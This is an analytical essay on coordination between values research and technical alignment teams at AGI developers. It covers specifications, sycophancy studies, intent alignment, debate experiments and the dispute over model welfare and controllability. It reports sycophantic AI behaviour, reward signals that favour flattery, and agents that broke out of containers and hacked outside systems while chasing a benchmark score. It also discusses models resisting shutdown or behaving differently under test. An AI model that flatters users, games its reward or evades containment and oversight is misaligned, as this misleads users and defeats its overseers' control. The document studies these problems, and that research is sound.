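# Coordination between values research and technical alignment research inside AGI developers

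## The two kinds of work and the stages at which they meet

An AGI developer is a company whose stated aim is to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. These companies do two kinds of research on how their systems should behave. Values work is the study of which values, norms and interests an AI system should serve, and how the system affects people and society. Technical alignment work is the study of how to make a system reliably pursue the aims someone has chosen for it, and how to check that it does.

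*The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium* (Duettmann, 2023) divides the work into two questions, how people can communicate their values to a machine that shares none of their biology or history, and what those values are. Duettmann, whose background is in philosophy, thought that AI researchers somewhat neglected the second question because it is less tractable and "feels a bit airy fairy". It is disputed whether the two questions can be answered separately. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that the technical and moral parts of alignment depend on each other.

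People in values work usually trained in philosophy, law or the social sciences. They argue from cases, interview people, study how the public uses AI, and use surveys, votes or discussions to find out what people want from an AI system, which is called elicitation. People in technical alignment work mostly come from computer science, mathematics or physics. They run training experiments, probe a model's internal computations and try to provoke bad behavior before users do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 3,555 papers from the research communities behind these two kinds of work, AI ethics and AI safety. Only the ethics papers discussed participatory methods with the people an AI system affects. Most work on reading a model's internals and monitoring its written reasoning appeared only in the safety papers.

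The same comparison found a large overlap, though. Both communities study how to elicit, model and learn human values, and each regards the topic as its own. Safety researchers tend to infer values from people's behavior or from their ratings of a model's answers, while ethics researchers have put more effort into eliciting the views of diverse groups.

### Five stages and one bad decision

A developer shapes a model's conduct in roughly five stages. Staff choose values, write a specification (a written statement of how the model should behave), train the model on it, test the result and observe the model in use. Companies differ in who does what, and a late stage often sends people back to an early one, but the usual arrangement looks like this:

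| Stage | Usual lead | What the lead needs from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing values | Values work | What a model can detect in a conversation, and which distinctions training can instill |
| Writing the specification | Values work, with technical, legal and product staff | Which rules the next model could learn, and which wording is too loose to test |
| Training | Technical alignment work | Rulings on cases where the values conflict, and a check on the scoring rules |
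| Testing | Technical alignment work | Judgments of which answers are acceptable, with reasons |
| Observing use | Values work | Tools for sorting conversations, and a place for the findings in the next training run |

Suppose a user has decided to put his retirement savings into his brother-in-law's restaurant without having seen the accounts. He writes that he is excited, that his wife is being negative about it, and that he would like to hear he is doing the right thing.

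**Choosing values.** A model advising the investor has to consider that the money is his, that he deserves the truth, that he may end up poor, and that he is hoping for some kindness. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), the specification for Anthropic's Claude models, says the model should respect a user's right to make decisions about their own life and also give weight to their long-term flourishing. It describes flattery as corrosive and moralizing as disrespectful, so the model should neither cheer the investor on nor lecture him, but it leaves open how hard the model should push.

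The answer depends partly on how much damage is done by sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. The evidence is mixed. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment on a broad set of decision tasks fixed in advance. An ordinary model's language was measurably sycophantic, but its advice tended to improve people's judgment. A more sycophantic version helped less. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) cites causal evidence that sycophantic answers make people less willing to repair their quarrels and more dependent on AI advice. The restaurant message involves both an investment and a quarrel with a wife, so neither finding settles the question.

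**Writing the specification.** OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a rule headed "Don't be sycophantic". Under this rule, the facts in an answer should not change with how a user phrases the question, and a user who wants a critique should get a "firm sounding board" rather than a sponge that doles out praise. In a nearby passage on white lies, a user who cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive it, and the example of a wrong answer is "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry."

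OpenAI lets a user override the rule with an explicit instruction but not with a hint. Reasonable readers could disagree about whether the investor's wish to hear that he is right is an instruction or a hint. Askell and Carlsmith leave less room for disagreement, since they want Claude to avoid even the white lies that most people consider polite.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes much of the writing as "translation", in which staff take existing work on behavior, safety and policy and make it simpler and more consistent. Dozens of employees have contributed text. The company calls the result "an interface, not an implementation" because it describes the desired behavior but not how to train models to produce it. OpenAI also tries to describe behavior at most about three months ahead of what its models can do, and judging that distance requires asking the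 people who train them. People from both fields also worked on Anthropic's constitution. Askell and Carlsmith, both philosophers, wrote much of it, and Chris Olah and Jared Kaplan, who are known for technical research, made significant contributions.

**Training.** In post-training, a developer shapes the behavior of a model that has already learned from large amounts of text. Much of this work relies on a reward signal, a score that the model is trained to increase. The score may come from people who compare answers, or from a second model that grades answers against a rubric. Someone therefore has to translate a value such as "be supportive but honest" into grading criteria, and even a sound value can be mistranslated at this step.

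*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) shows how training a model on a value that nobody objects to can produce behavior that nobody intended. The team, at Meta, searched 3,602 values for ones likely to make an automated grader favor sycophantic answers, and picked 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then trained a small model against rubrics that emphasized some of these values and against paired rubrics that suppressed them. After 1,000 training steps, the emphasized rubrics had produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement, meaning agreement where the user's claim called for correction. This was a modest effect in a tiny model, and the team had chosen the values because they looked risky. Values picked at random pushed in both directions.

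Preference data from human raters has a related problem. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between answers, voters leaned toward the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points when a user had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. In a dataset built to study diverse values, annotators from five countries leaned toward the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the measured preference depends on who is asked, which examples they see and what judgment they have to make. A dataset that looks technical therefore also depends on choices about elicitation.

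**Testing.** *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI measures compliance with its specification. The evaluation uses 596 short conversations to cover 225 clauses, an average of fewer than three per clause. A grading model reads the specification, the conversation and a short rubric, then scores the answer from 1 to 7. It grades each answer five times, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliance. GPT-4o, released in 2024, complied 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. People checked the rubrics by labeling sample answers as compliant or not, so the meaning of these percentages depends on human judgment about values.

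Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously and note that their prompts are simple, everyday ones. This matters a good deal for the restaurant case. *SyPS* (2026) reports that models respond to social cues in the wording, so tests with a single neutral prompt may understate sycophancy toward real users, who express confidence, distress or a desire for validation. A test that measures only flattery can also reward excessive criticism, because a model that scolded every investor would score well. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* therefore reports measures of over-criticism alongside measures of flattery.

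**Observing use.** Products include things that short tests leave out, such as a remembered profile of the user. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile directly before the user's message, inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points across 14 models, the largest deployment effect they measured.

Anthropic sampled one million real conversations from March and April 2026, kept roughly 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and used a classifier to pick out requests for personal guidance. It also assessed sycophancy by checking whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted, Anthropic reported sycophantic behavior in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those on relationships and 38% of those on spirituality.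 Anthropic used the findings in preparing training data for its next models, and in relationship guidance Claude Opus 4.7 showed half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6. The company used its own definition of sycophancy and its own classifier, so the size of the improvement depends on both.

Developers also revise the specification based on what they learn from use. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in October 2025 the company added guidance on acknowledging a distressed user's feelings without reinforcing inaccurate beliefs. In August 2026 it clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises, which would include the claim that a restaurant cannot fail. Developers can also act faster on what they observe, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flattering.

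### How the two communities grew apart

Most values work grew out of AI ethics and most technical alignment work out of AI safety, though a safety researcher may write rules about honesty and a fairness researcher may work on training code. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), both fields have older roots in the ethics of technology, the social study of science and safety engineering, and began to take their present form in the mid-2010s. Ethics researchers gathered around principles such as fairness, transparency and accountability, and around two conferences that began in 2018, FAccT and AIES. Safety researchers have no peer-reviewed conference exclusively for their field, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out, and often publish preprints and blog posts instead. Someone who reads only one community's usual outlets could therefore miss most of the other's work.

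In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) considers the difference between the two fields mostly one of emphasis. AI safety concentrates on the risk that highly capable systems escape human control and possibly wipe out humanity, while AI ethics concentrates on problems that present systems cause, such as bias, deepfakes and loss of privacy. The two fields quarrel over attention and money. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson took leave to work at OpenAI in 2022, he had only recently learned that the two terms were not synonyms and that the communities, in his words, "despise each other".

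A disagreement among researchers working on AI's risks to society came into public view in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter. It called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and over 30,000 people signed it. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) recounts how another group of these researchers attacked the letter for dwelling on speculative dangers and disregarding harms the industry was already causing. Some critics added that talk of extinction serves AI companies because it makes their products sound powerful. People on the safety side replied that their critics were dismissing catastrophic risks without sound arguments.

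Häggström, who says he sympathizes more with the safety side, finds that calls for the other side to keep quiet come overwhelmingly from AI ethics. Bristow and colleagues also record slights from safety advocates, including some who dismissed ethical concerns as "pet issues". It is unclear whether the two fields compete for attention. Häggström cites two studies suggesting they may not, neither of which he calls conclusive. An early study found that attention and resources for AI ethics rose after the 2023 letters, and in an experiment, people who had first read about AI safety became more supportive of work on ethical problems.

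### Are there two camps at all?

Bristow and colleagues object to this division altogether. They describe "Ethics" and "Alignment" as stereotypes of groups that overlap and disagree internally, and say the two labels leave out many people: security specialists, regulators, open-source developers, those who want AI to advance faster, and most of the world outside the rich countries. People also disagree on questions that do not split neatly between the two groups, such as whether openly released models are dangerous or whether the concentration of power in AI companies is undemocratic. Both supposed sides tend to think that technology companies do not take their responsibilities seriously, and they support many of the same policies.

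This is right about people's opinions, and it is a good reason not to guess a researcher's views from a job title. It is a weaker objection to the division of labor, because a developer can employ staff with many different outlooks and still have one team that decides what the restaurant investor should hear and another that builds the reward signal. Bristow and colleagues themselves note that the communities come from different disciplines and in many cases have not substantively interacted. This is consistent with Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's finding that 95.4% of the papers they classified do not seriously engage with the other field.

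### Three ways to fail

The worry about missing contact covers three different failures, all of which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention, and which call for different remedies.

One problem is that the two teams can duplicate each other's work. A values team might survey the public on when encouragement becomes flattery while an alignment team labels its own examples of the same thing, with neither aware of the other's work. This wastes time, though perhaps not all of it is wasted, since two independent measurements that agree are stronger evidence than one. A shared reading list or a regular meeting would prevent much of the waste.

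Results can also fail to reach the people who need them in a usable form. Suppose the staff who study conversations learn that a quarter of relationship advice is sycophantic and circulate the percentage in a report, but the training team needs example conversations and a scoring rule. A handover passes a result from one group to the other in a form the receiver can use. More meetings will not produce one unless somebody has the job of converting the result.

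There are also questions that neither group takes up, such as whether the rubric for supportiveness rewards agreeing with a man who is about to lose his savings. A philosopher may consider the matter closed once the specification contains both "supportive" and "honest". An engineer may take the rubric as given and check only whether the score goes up. The Meta team did ask the question, and found something, but asking it is not part of either group's job. Better handovers would not help, because neither group has a result to hand over. A developer would have to assign the question to someone who understands both the value and the rubric. This failure is also the hardest to document, because papers seldom mention questions that the researchers didn't think of.

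## Arguments over whether values and technique can be worked on separately

Values researchers and technical alignment researchers can safely work apart only if each group can make progress without the other's answers. Separability is the claim that both groups can do this and that someone can combine their results later. The claim is attractive because philosophers have disagreed about ethics for more than two thousand years, and an engineering team with a release date cannot wait for them to agree.

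### Christiano's helpful assistant

The best-known argument for working on values and technique separately comes from Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he calls an AI system A aligned with its operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He describes alignment as the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing, "not the problem of figuring out ...". In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he used the more specific name "intent alignment".

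Christiano has in mind a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to be useful to a person, H. The assistant may misread an instruction, overlook a side effect or not know all of H's preferences, and still count as aligned, because the definition covers motives, not knowledge or ability. Suppose the assistant buys apples because they believe H likes them, when H prefers oranges. The assistant has failed on a *de re* reading, which looks at what H in fact wants, but has succeeded on the *de dicto* reading Christiano intends, which looks at whether the assistant was acting on the aim "do what H wants". An aligned assistant would also ask H about the fruit if the choice mattered enough to H to be worth the interruption.

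An intent-aligned model talking to the man with the restaurant plan would therefore try to do what he wants. He has asked for reassurance, and presumably he also wants some savings left in five years. The model would have to work out which of these he cares about more, and a model that tried honestly and got it wrong would still be aligned. It would consider his wife's interests only so far as he cares about her.

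Christiano says a broader definition would be defensible, but he prefers the narrow one because he thinks the problems it leaves out are much less urgent and probably need totally different techniques. There is a sensible argument for working on the narrow problem first. The quality of a model's specification hardly matters if the model is covertly working against its operator. If the model is trying to help, people can correct its moral mistakes, and it may help find them.

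The boundary between values work and technical work is less clear than it looks, as Christiano partly concedes. He calls the phrase "what H wants" even more problematic than "trying", and says that clarifying it in a way that could inform an AI's behavior is part of the alignment problem. Yet he lists "understanding what humans want" as a separate problem. Technical researchers would then have to settle what it means for a person to want something, while someone else finds out what people want. It seems unlikely that either group could get far without talking to the other.

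It is also unclear who H is. A commercial model has a developer, business customers, users and many people who never use it but are affected by it. Korinek and Balwit's *Aligned with Whom?* distinguishes direct alignment, which concerns the goals of whoever operates a system, from social alignment, which concerns its effects on larger groups. *What are human values* (2024) gives the example of a political campaign. A model might faithfully help a client win votes and, under pressure from rival campaigns, develop persuasion so powerful that it damages everyone's ability to tell what is true.

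Christiano could answer that this model is aligned and that the damage belongs to a different problem. That answer is consistent, and researchers do need a name for the narrow problem. But although the definition separates the two problems for research, a developer releases one model, and that model will treat voters in some way whether or not anyone has worked on how it should.

### Gabriel's reply

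Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, makes the fullest case against working on values and technique separately. Gabriel, who works at DeepMind, calls the choice of values the normative half of the problem and the rest the technical half. He then describes the "simple thesis" that engineers can solve the technical problem in a way that lets people "load" whatever values they like later. Some who hold it also assume that the philosophical work can be done later.

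Gabriel tests the thesis against reinforcement learning, the training method that seemed to him most promising for advanced AI. A reinforcement learning agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and learns to maximize the expected total reward. Act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that creates the most happiness, has the same structure, with happiness in place of reward. Gabriel infers that engineers will probably find it easier to align such agents with utilitarianism and similar theories than with other moral theories.

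Rights are the clearest difficulty. A right not to be harmed is meant to hold however much other people would gain from the harm, but in a sum, a large enough gain elsewhere outweighs any finite penalty. Engineers can instead make the right a constraint on what the agent may do, but Gabriel notes that the most promising methods require them to specify the constraint fully in advance, and that agents tend to respect it only approximately. Theories on which people should have *enough* of something, rather than the most, also fit awkwardly, though researchers have proposed agents that are indifferent among a top tier of good outcomes. Kantian theories are harder still, since the agent would have to understand what a reason is and test it against hypothetical cases, which most agents in 2020 could not do.

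Gabriel argues that engineers who have a machine learn values from people still face the moral question in another form. In inverse reinforcement learning, roughly, engineers show an agent human behavior and have it infer what reward the people seem to be pursuing, instead of giving it a reward directly. Someone still has to choose which moral expert the machine copies, or decide whether to include sociopaths in a large dataset it learns from. And no amount of data on what people do can establish what they ought to do, because people could be mistaken.

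He then goes through six things a system might align with. They come apart quite sharply when applied to the restaurant investor:

| Target | What the model would do for the investor | Gabriel's main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Tell him he is doing the right thing, because he asked | Literal obedience, as in the story of King Midas |
| Expressed intentions | Work out what he meant by asking, and do that | People can intend things that are irrational, misinformed or harmful |
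| Revealed preferences | Infer from past choices that he likes backing his family | Many different preferences fit the same behavior, and people make bad choices |
| Informed preferences | Advise what he would want if he had read the accounts | Well-informed people can still want to harm themselves or others |
| Interest or well-being | Try to protect his retirement | A person is not entitled to everything that would benefit him, and other people's interests conflict with his |
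| Values | Weigh his freedom, his security and his wife's claims by moral principles | People disagree about the principles and about who should choose them |

Christiano's definition belongs near the top of this table, although an assistant trying to learn what H wants would also draw on the rows below. Gabriel prefers the bottom row because principles can combine the others. Mill's harm principle, for example, lets people act as they wish unless they would harm someone else. A system built on such a rule could follow its user most of the time and stop at certain limits.

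Gabriel treats the remaining disagreement, over principles, as a question of politics rather than moral philosophy. He argues that even if someone discovered the true moral theory, they could not persuade everyone of it, and building it into powerful machines anyway would be a form of domination. The task is to find a fair way for people who will go on disagreeing to choose principles, and he discusses three possibilities.

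People with different outlooks may already accept some of the same principles for different reasons, which the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus. Gabriel's leading candidate is human rights, which thinkers have justified within African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. Almost everyone endorses rights against being harmed, but these only rule out certain actions and give little guidance on the rest. Rights to goods such as health care would give a system more guidance but have less support. Gabriel also considers published codes of AI ethics. A review of 84 codes found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed substantially over what these words meant. It also found that companies had produced the largest share, and that Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America had little part in writing them.

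One can also ask what people would agree to if nobody could impose a view. In Rawls's thought experiment, people choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing their place in society or even their own moral beliefs. Gabriel expects that they would want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he thinks they would keep opportunities for human control and oppose large gaps between the winners and losers from AI. In a strong version, a system would have to benefit the world's worst-off people to count as aligned, which would disqualify most commercial products.

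The remaining approach is to combine people's actual views. Adding up everyone's preferences is difficult because theorems, starting with the work of Condorcet and Kenneth Arrow, show that any rule for turning individual rankings into a consistent overall ranking will break some condition that looks mild. Gabriel has more hope for discussion and voting on high-level principles. A vote also gives the principles legitimacy, because people have actually endorsed them and not just been offered a philosopher's reasons for them. He leaves open who would vote, in what forum, and whether as individuals or as states.

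### What the reply establishes

Gabriel concludes that the techniques and the values are "not fully independent", and that the normative questions should form part of a combined research agenda. The first claim is well supported, but it is weaker than saying that nobody can work on the two separately. Although the available techniques limit which values can be built into a system, people can still debate which values to choose without working on the techniques.

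Gabriel's own paper is a fair example. Its last third, on human rights, the veil of ignorance and voting, hardly mentions training methods, and he could have written most of it without knowing what reinforcement learning is. He does need one kind of technical information, a description of the product, because people behind the veil would choose different principles for a personal assistant than for a system that runs public services. A colleague could supply that description in an afternoon.

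The argument from reinforcement learning is also weaker than it was. Developers now begin with a language model trained on a great deal of writing about rights, duties and reasons, and they give it a specification in ordinary prose. This makes the capacities that Kantian ethics requires seem more attainable. The reward signal can still distort a value during training, as the Meta team found with values such as supportiveness, but this falls far short of showing that some moral theories cannot be built into a model.

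His point about data has held up better. Choosing whose judgments to train on is a choice about values, whether or not anyone calls it that. The split between Chatbot Arena's voters and other raters is an example. A technical team that makes this choice has already built in some values, even if it expects values to be added later.

So values work and technical work constrain each other at particular points, but much of each can be done without the other. Gabriel allows that the simple thesis may be a good design principle even if it is not yet true, and that researchers could deliberately build systems that accept a wide range of values. This seems logically right to me, and it means that how separable the two are depends partly on what engineers choose to build.

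### Studying the people who do the judging

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then both at OpenAI, drew a closer connection between values and technique, through psychology rather than moral philosophy. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) starts from a technical plan in which researchers ask people a very large number of questions about which action is better, train a model on the answers, and then train an AI system to do well according to that model. If people answered reliably, the only remaining uncertainty would be about machine learning.

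People's answers are unreliable because they have biases, they lack expertise, and some questions take more thought than anyone can give them. Asking "do you prefer A or B?" may also get a worse answer than asking which is better in light of a particular argument. Irving and Askell would like to aim for the answer a person would give if they were shown their biases, had all the relevant knowledge, and had unlimited time to think, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. They admit that this idea may not be well defined for real people.

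Irving and Askell's main example is a training method called debate. Two AI systems defend rival answers to a question, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner. They hope that honesty is the best strategy, because an honest debater can point out the flaw in a lie even when the judge would have missed it. But a prejudiced judge might reward arguments that play to the prejudice, and training would then produce a system skilled at flattery. Irving and Askell suspect that there is a threshold of judge quality above which debate would improve on judges' unaided judgment and below which it would amplify their faults. Nobody knew which side of the threshold ordinary people fall on.

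No AI system in 2019 could hold such a debate in ordinary language, so they proposed putting people in the machines' place. The experiment would run as follows:

1. The researchers pick a question whose answer they and the debaters know but the judge does not, and for which a false answer sounds plausible.
2. They assign one debater to argue for the truth and the other to lie.
3. They give the judge a few facts to check, such as a sentence from Wikipedia, but not enough to settle the matter.
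4. They show the finished transcript to further judges, so that a nervous voice or a long pause does not give the liar away.
5. They record who wins, and repeat the exercise with practiced debaters, trained judges, teams of judges or different rules.

The debaters need practice because the question is whether the *winning* strategy is honest. If the dishonest debaters lie badly, honesty wins, but the researchers don't learn whether it would also win against a machine that lies well.

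Irving and Askell had tried a few of these debates informally. In one, two debaters could see a picture of a cat or a dog, but the judge could not. At the end, each debater could reveal a single pixel, the only evidence guaranteed to be true. The honest player usually won by making the liar commit to claims about smaller and smaller regions of the picture. But a judge could spoil the game by giving each player fifteen seconds to name as many details as possible, because people find it hard to invent details quickly and a computer might not.

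They also held debates between experts about theoretical computer science. In one, even the layperson in the room believed the liar, having misunderstood the question. The honest debater didn't notice the misunderstanding, so it went uncorrected. In a later debate, on how fast quantum computers can solve a certain kind of logic problem, they let the judge ask questions throughout, and every judge picked the honest debater. These were pilots with a handful of people, and Irving and Askell say that the transcripts are not real data. But the pilots suggest that a small change in the rules, which a machine learning team might never think to test, can determine whether the method works.

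This counts against the simple thesis in a way that Gabriel's argument does not. If debate fails with human judges, the technical problem stays unsolved however good the machine learning is, so the work on people cannot wait until the technique is ready. Still, the experiments would be easy to divide and hand over. Someone who understands training has to help design the game, but a psychologist with no background in machine learning could run it and report which set of rules did best. The technical work depends on social science, but the proposal doesn't require engineers to know which moral theory is right.

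Researchers have less need for human stand-ins now that language models can hold these debates, but they still need to know how good the judges are.

### Very few jobs?

One objection on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many readers are choosing careers, was that this work creates very few jobs. Irving and Askell's paper gives some reason to expect the opposite. They thought that aligning an AGI might involve thousands to tens of thousands of people answering questions and judging debates in millions of short interactions, along with many social science researchers to get the best out of them.

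By 2026 some people with this sort of background had reached influential positions. Askell had moved to Anthropic and become one of the two main writers of Claude's constitution, and Gabriel had been doing philosophy at DeepMind since before his 2020 paper. These examples show that developers have some use for philosophers, but the objection was about how many they would need, and two people can largely write a document like the constitution. Askell and Gabriel are also philosophers, whereas the paper mainly asked for experimental social scientists. The objection may well have been right about careers, but it was a poor guide to whether the work matters, since one person who drafts a specification can affect every conversation a model has.

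### Leike's channel for public values

Irving and Askell mostly set aside disagreement and wrote about aligning a system with one person. Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, took up the harder case in *A proposal for importing society's values*, published in March 2023 in his newsletter *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. He observed that systems like ChatGPT already face questions such as whether to refuse a request for a racist joke or what to tell someone who asks about abortion. Later systems may help decide which scientific research to pursue or which drugs to approve. Experts can settle some of these questions, but others depend on values.

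Leike proposes simulating public deliberation. A developer would recruit small groups of people who represent the wider population, let them learn about a question with help from AI, and record their discussions. It would then train a language model on many such records. When a new question came up, the model would simulate the discussion such a group would have, and the AI system would act on the outcome. A model takes minutes to reach a view that would take a real group days, so the method could cover far more questions than any assembly could.

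The subtitle describes this as building towards "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 term for what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Leike replaces that rather grand idea with one a company could start working on.

This is probably the most practical version of separability. Technical staff build a way for the public to supply values, and neither group has to wait for philosophers to agree. It is also a weaker claim than the simple thesis, because the public keeps supplying values for as long as the system is in use.

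The channel's design affects what comes through it. Someone has to decide what the participants read before they start, what happens when a group splits evenly, and whether the population is a company's users, a country or the world. The simulation may also be worse for people whose views rarely appear in models' training text, and the only way to find out is to convene real groups on some of the same questions and compare the results. Leike says he is not a social scientist and does not mean to dismiss the fields that study these matters. A developer that adopted his proposal would need those fields to build the channel, before the public had supplied anything.

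Gabriel also worries that whole societies have accepted serious injustices. A method that faithfully carried a society's views into training would pass these on. Better deliberation might reduce the problem, but a developer that blocked certain results in advance would be choosing values itself. Researchers have since run experiments that use public input in training, though most use simpler methods than Leike's.

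### Does a model's welfare affect its control?

A dispute between Microsoft and Anthropic is a harder test because it concerns a value that may change how well the technique works. On 1 December 2026, TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* reported remarks by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division. Suleyman said that telling a model during training that its makers will protect its welfare and consider its feelings is "setting things up to be extremely difficult to control". He said Microsoft would not do it while he was there.

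Suleyman had argued in September, in an essay titled *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026), that a model trained to think it may have interests and rights will tend to act as if it has them, and that people will struggle to control a very capable system that behaves this way. He also holds that AI systems are not conscious and that consciousness very likely depends on biology, but his argument about control does not depend on either claim. He told Reuters that he wants developers to remove all speculation about consciousness from their training documents, though he also credited Anthropic with good intentions (Dastin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic’s approach to AI consciousness*).

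Anthropic does not claim that Claude is conscious. According to passages of Claude's constitution that Suleyman quotes, the company is unsure whether Claude is a moral patient (a being whose interests count morally), but considers the possibility serious enough to warrant caution. Anthropic has acted on this in small ways. It interviewed one model, Claude Opus 3, about its preferences when it retired the model, and since the autumn it has banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models.

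*微软AI负责人苏莱曼向Anthropic开炮* (2026), a Chinese news report on the dispute from IT之家, summarizes what the constitution says about control. Claude should not obey anyone blindly, including Anthropic, and it must not undermine legitimate human oversight, so it may object but not sabotage. Anthropic also accepts that parts of its approach could turn out to be fundamentally wrong.

Suleyman claims that this particular value makes the system less controllable. If he is right, the two kinds of work are not separable here. A values team working alone could weigh the chance that a model has interests against the downsides of being careful, and reach an answer that the technical team cannot safely instill.

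The evidence for Suleyman's view is thin. His most vivid example is an incident in which roughly 1,200 AI agents, working to maximize their score on a benchmark, broke out of their containers, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and hacked into outside systems. Suleyman asks readers to imagine that these agents had also believed they had rights, but by his own account they were pursuing a score. The incident shows that control can fail without beliefs about welfare and that the stakes are high when it does, but not that such beliefs would have made things worse. One could also argue that a model that expects fair treatment has less reason to resist its developer, though that claim is equally untested in this dispute.

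Suleyman has a stronger complaint about training. Anthropic trains Claude on a document that describes Claude's moral status as uncertain, so nobody learns anything when Claude expresses the same uncertainty. In this case values work depends on training decisions, rather than the reverse. People in values work would like to know whether a model has interests, and its own reports are an obvious place to look, but a decision about training has spoiled them as evidence. Removing the passages would not fully fix this, since the model would still have learned to talk about feelings from a vast amount of human writing. A developer that trained its model to deny having feelings would have the same problem, because the denials would also be a product of training.

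A company also cannot avoid questions about values by leaving them out. Microsoft is drafting a code for "humanist" AI that, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026), would forbid systems from resisting shutdown, avoiding oversight or behaving differently when they detect a test. According to the Chinese report, the code's core principle is that people matter more than AI. Many people would agree, but that is still a judgment about values, and Microsoft held a nine-week public consultation on the guidelines.

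An experiment could settle a good part of the disagreement. Researchers could train copies of one model with and without the passages on welfare, and other copies with and without permission to object to instructions, then compare how the copies respond to shutdown and oversight. Suleyman criticizes the talk of welfare and the idea of Claude as a conscientious objector together, but a model could be trained with either one alone. The experiment would need someone who understands the philosophy to write the passages so that only one thing changes at a time, and someone else to build tests that a model does not recognize as tests.

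## Ways of dividing the work, and what each costs

A company that ran the experiment on welfare and control would have to decide which teams its philosopher and engineer belong to, what they give each other, and who decides when they disagree. It would have roughly four options. The values staff can write a specification for the technical teams, or they can join those teams. The company can also combine both groups into one team, or keep two teams and employ people who work in both and share results between them. A large company can do several of these at once.

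Much of the evidence on how these arrangements work comes from fairness teams at technology companies and from medical AI. Their products differ from an AGI developer's, but the jobs are similar.

### Handover through a specification

Values staff write the specification, and technical staff train and test models against it. Technical staff should send back questions about clauses that nobody can test or that two people read differently. This arrangement probably takes the least staff time, since the groups hardly need to meet, and it leaves a text that outsiders can criticize.

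Trainers decide whatever the specification leaves open, often without realizing it, even though its writers are formally responsible for settling disputes about it. In the restaurant case, whoever writes the grading rubric decides how many points a warning about the accounts is worth.

The document may also be too abstract to use. For *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*, Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) spoke to 23 practitioners from 17 companies who had worked on fairness with colleagues in other roles. One data scientist called the public guidelines "usually too abstract", and another struggled to tell which fairness metric suited a given product. Some staff filled in the missing detail themselves. A product manager at a company with more than 25,000 employees added examples to its guidelines to show what they meant for a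 product that detects sentiment in text. A data scientist worked with user researchers on a glossary that explained the metrics through real situations in health care. This work made the guidance easier for colleagues to use, but it went beyond anyone's job description.

A written handover also makes it easy for each side to hold the other responsible. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Widder and Nafus interviewed engineers and found that people who build systems from separate modules take responsibility only for the parts they control. *Thinking Upstream* (2023) reports that developers early in the chain thought their product was too general to need ethical scrutiny, while those further along felt unequipped to fix the problems they inherited. Similarly, an AGI developer could end up with neither group taking responsibility for the restaurant investor rubric.

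### Values staff inside technical teams

Researchers in medical AI call this embedded ethics. *Embedded Ethics in Practice* (Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2024) describes seven health projects in which ethicists or social scientists joined the engineers' regular meetings, worked in the same building where possible, and studied how the team made its choices. They contributed mostly through comments, short presentations and workshop discussions, but some of their results were quite technical. In one project, researchers tested models that look for anomalies in chest X-rays and found that the gap in performance between men and women was larger among old patients, which put old women at a particular disadvantage. In another, workshop discussions informed the limitations section of a joint paper on classifying skin lesions. The paper also included a model card, a short statement of what a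 model is for and where it falls short.

The embedded researcher advises and the project team decides, so the team may reject a good argument. Under *embedded ethics*, an earlier proposal for medical AI, ethicists should state which ethical position they are arguing from and why it suits the project. This at least gives engineers something specific to disagree with. Bleher and Braun (2023), in *Reflections on Putting AI Ethics into Practice*, ask who is responsible for ethics under such an approach. The danger is that engineers leave ethics to the ethicist.

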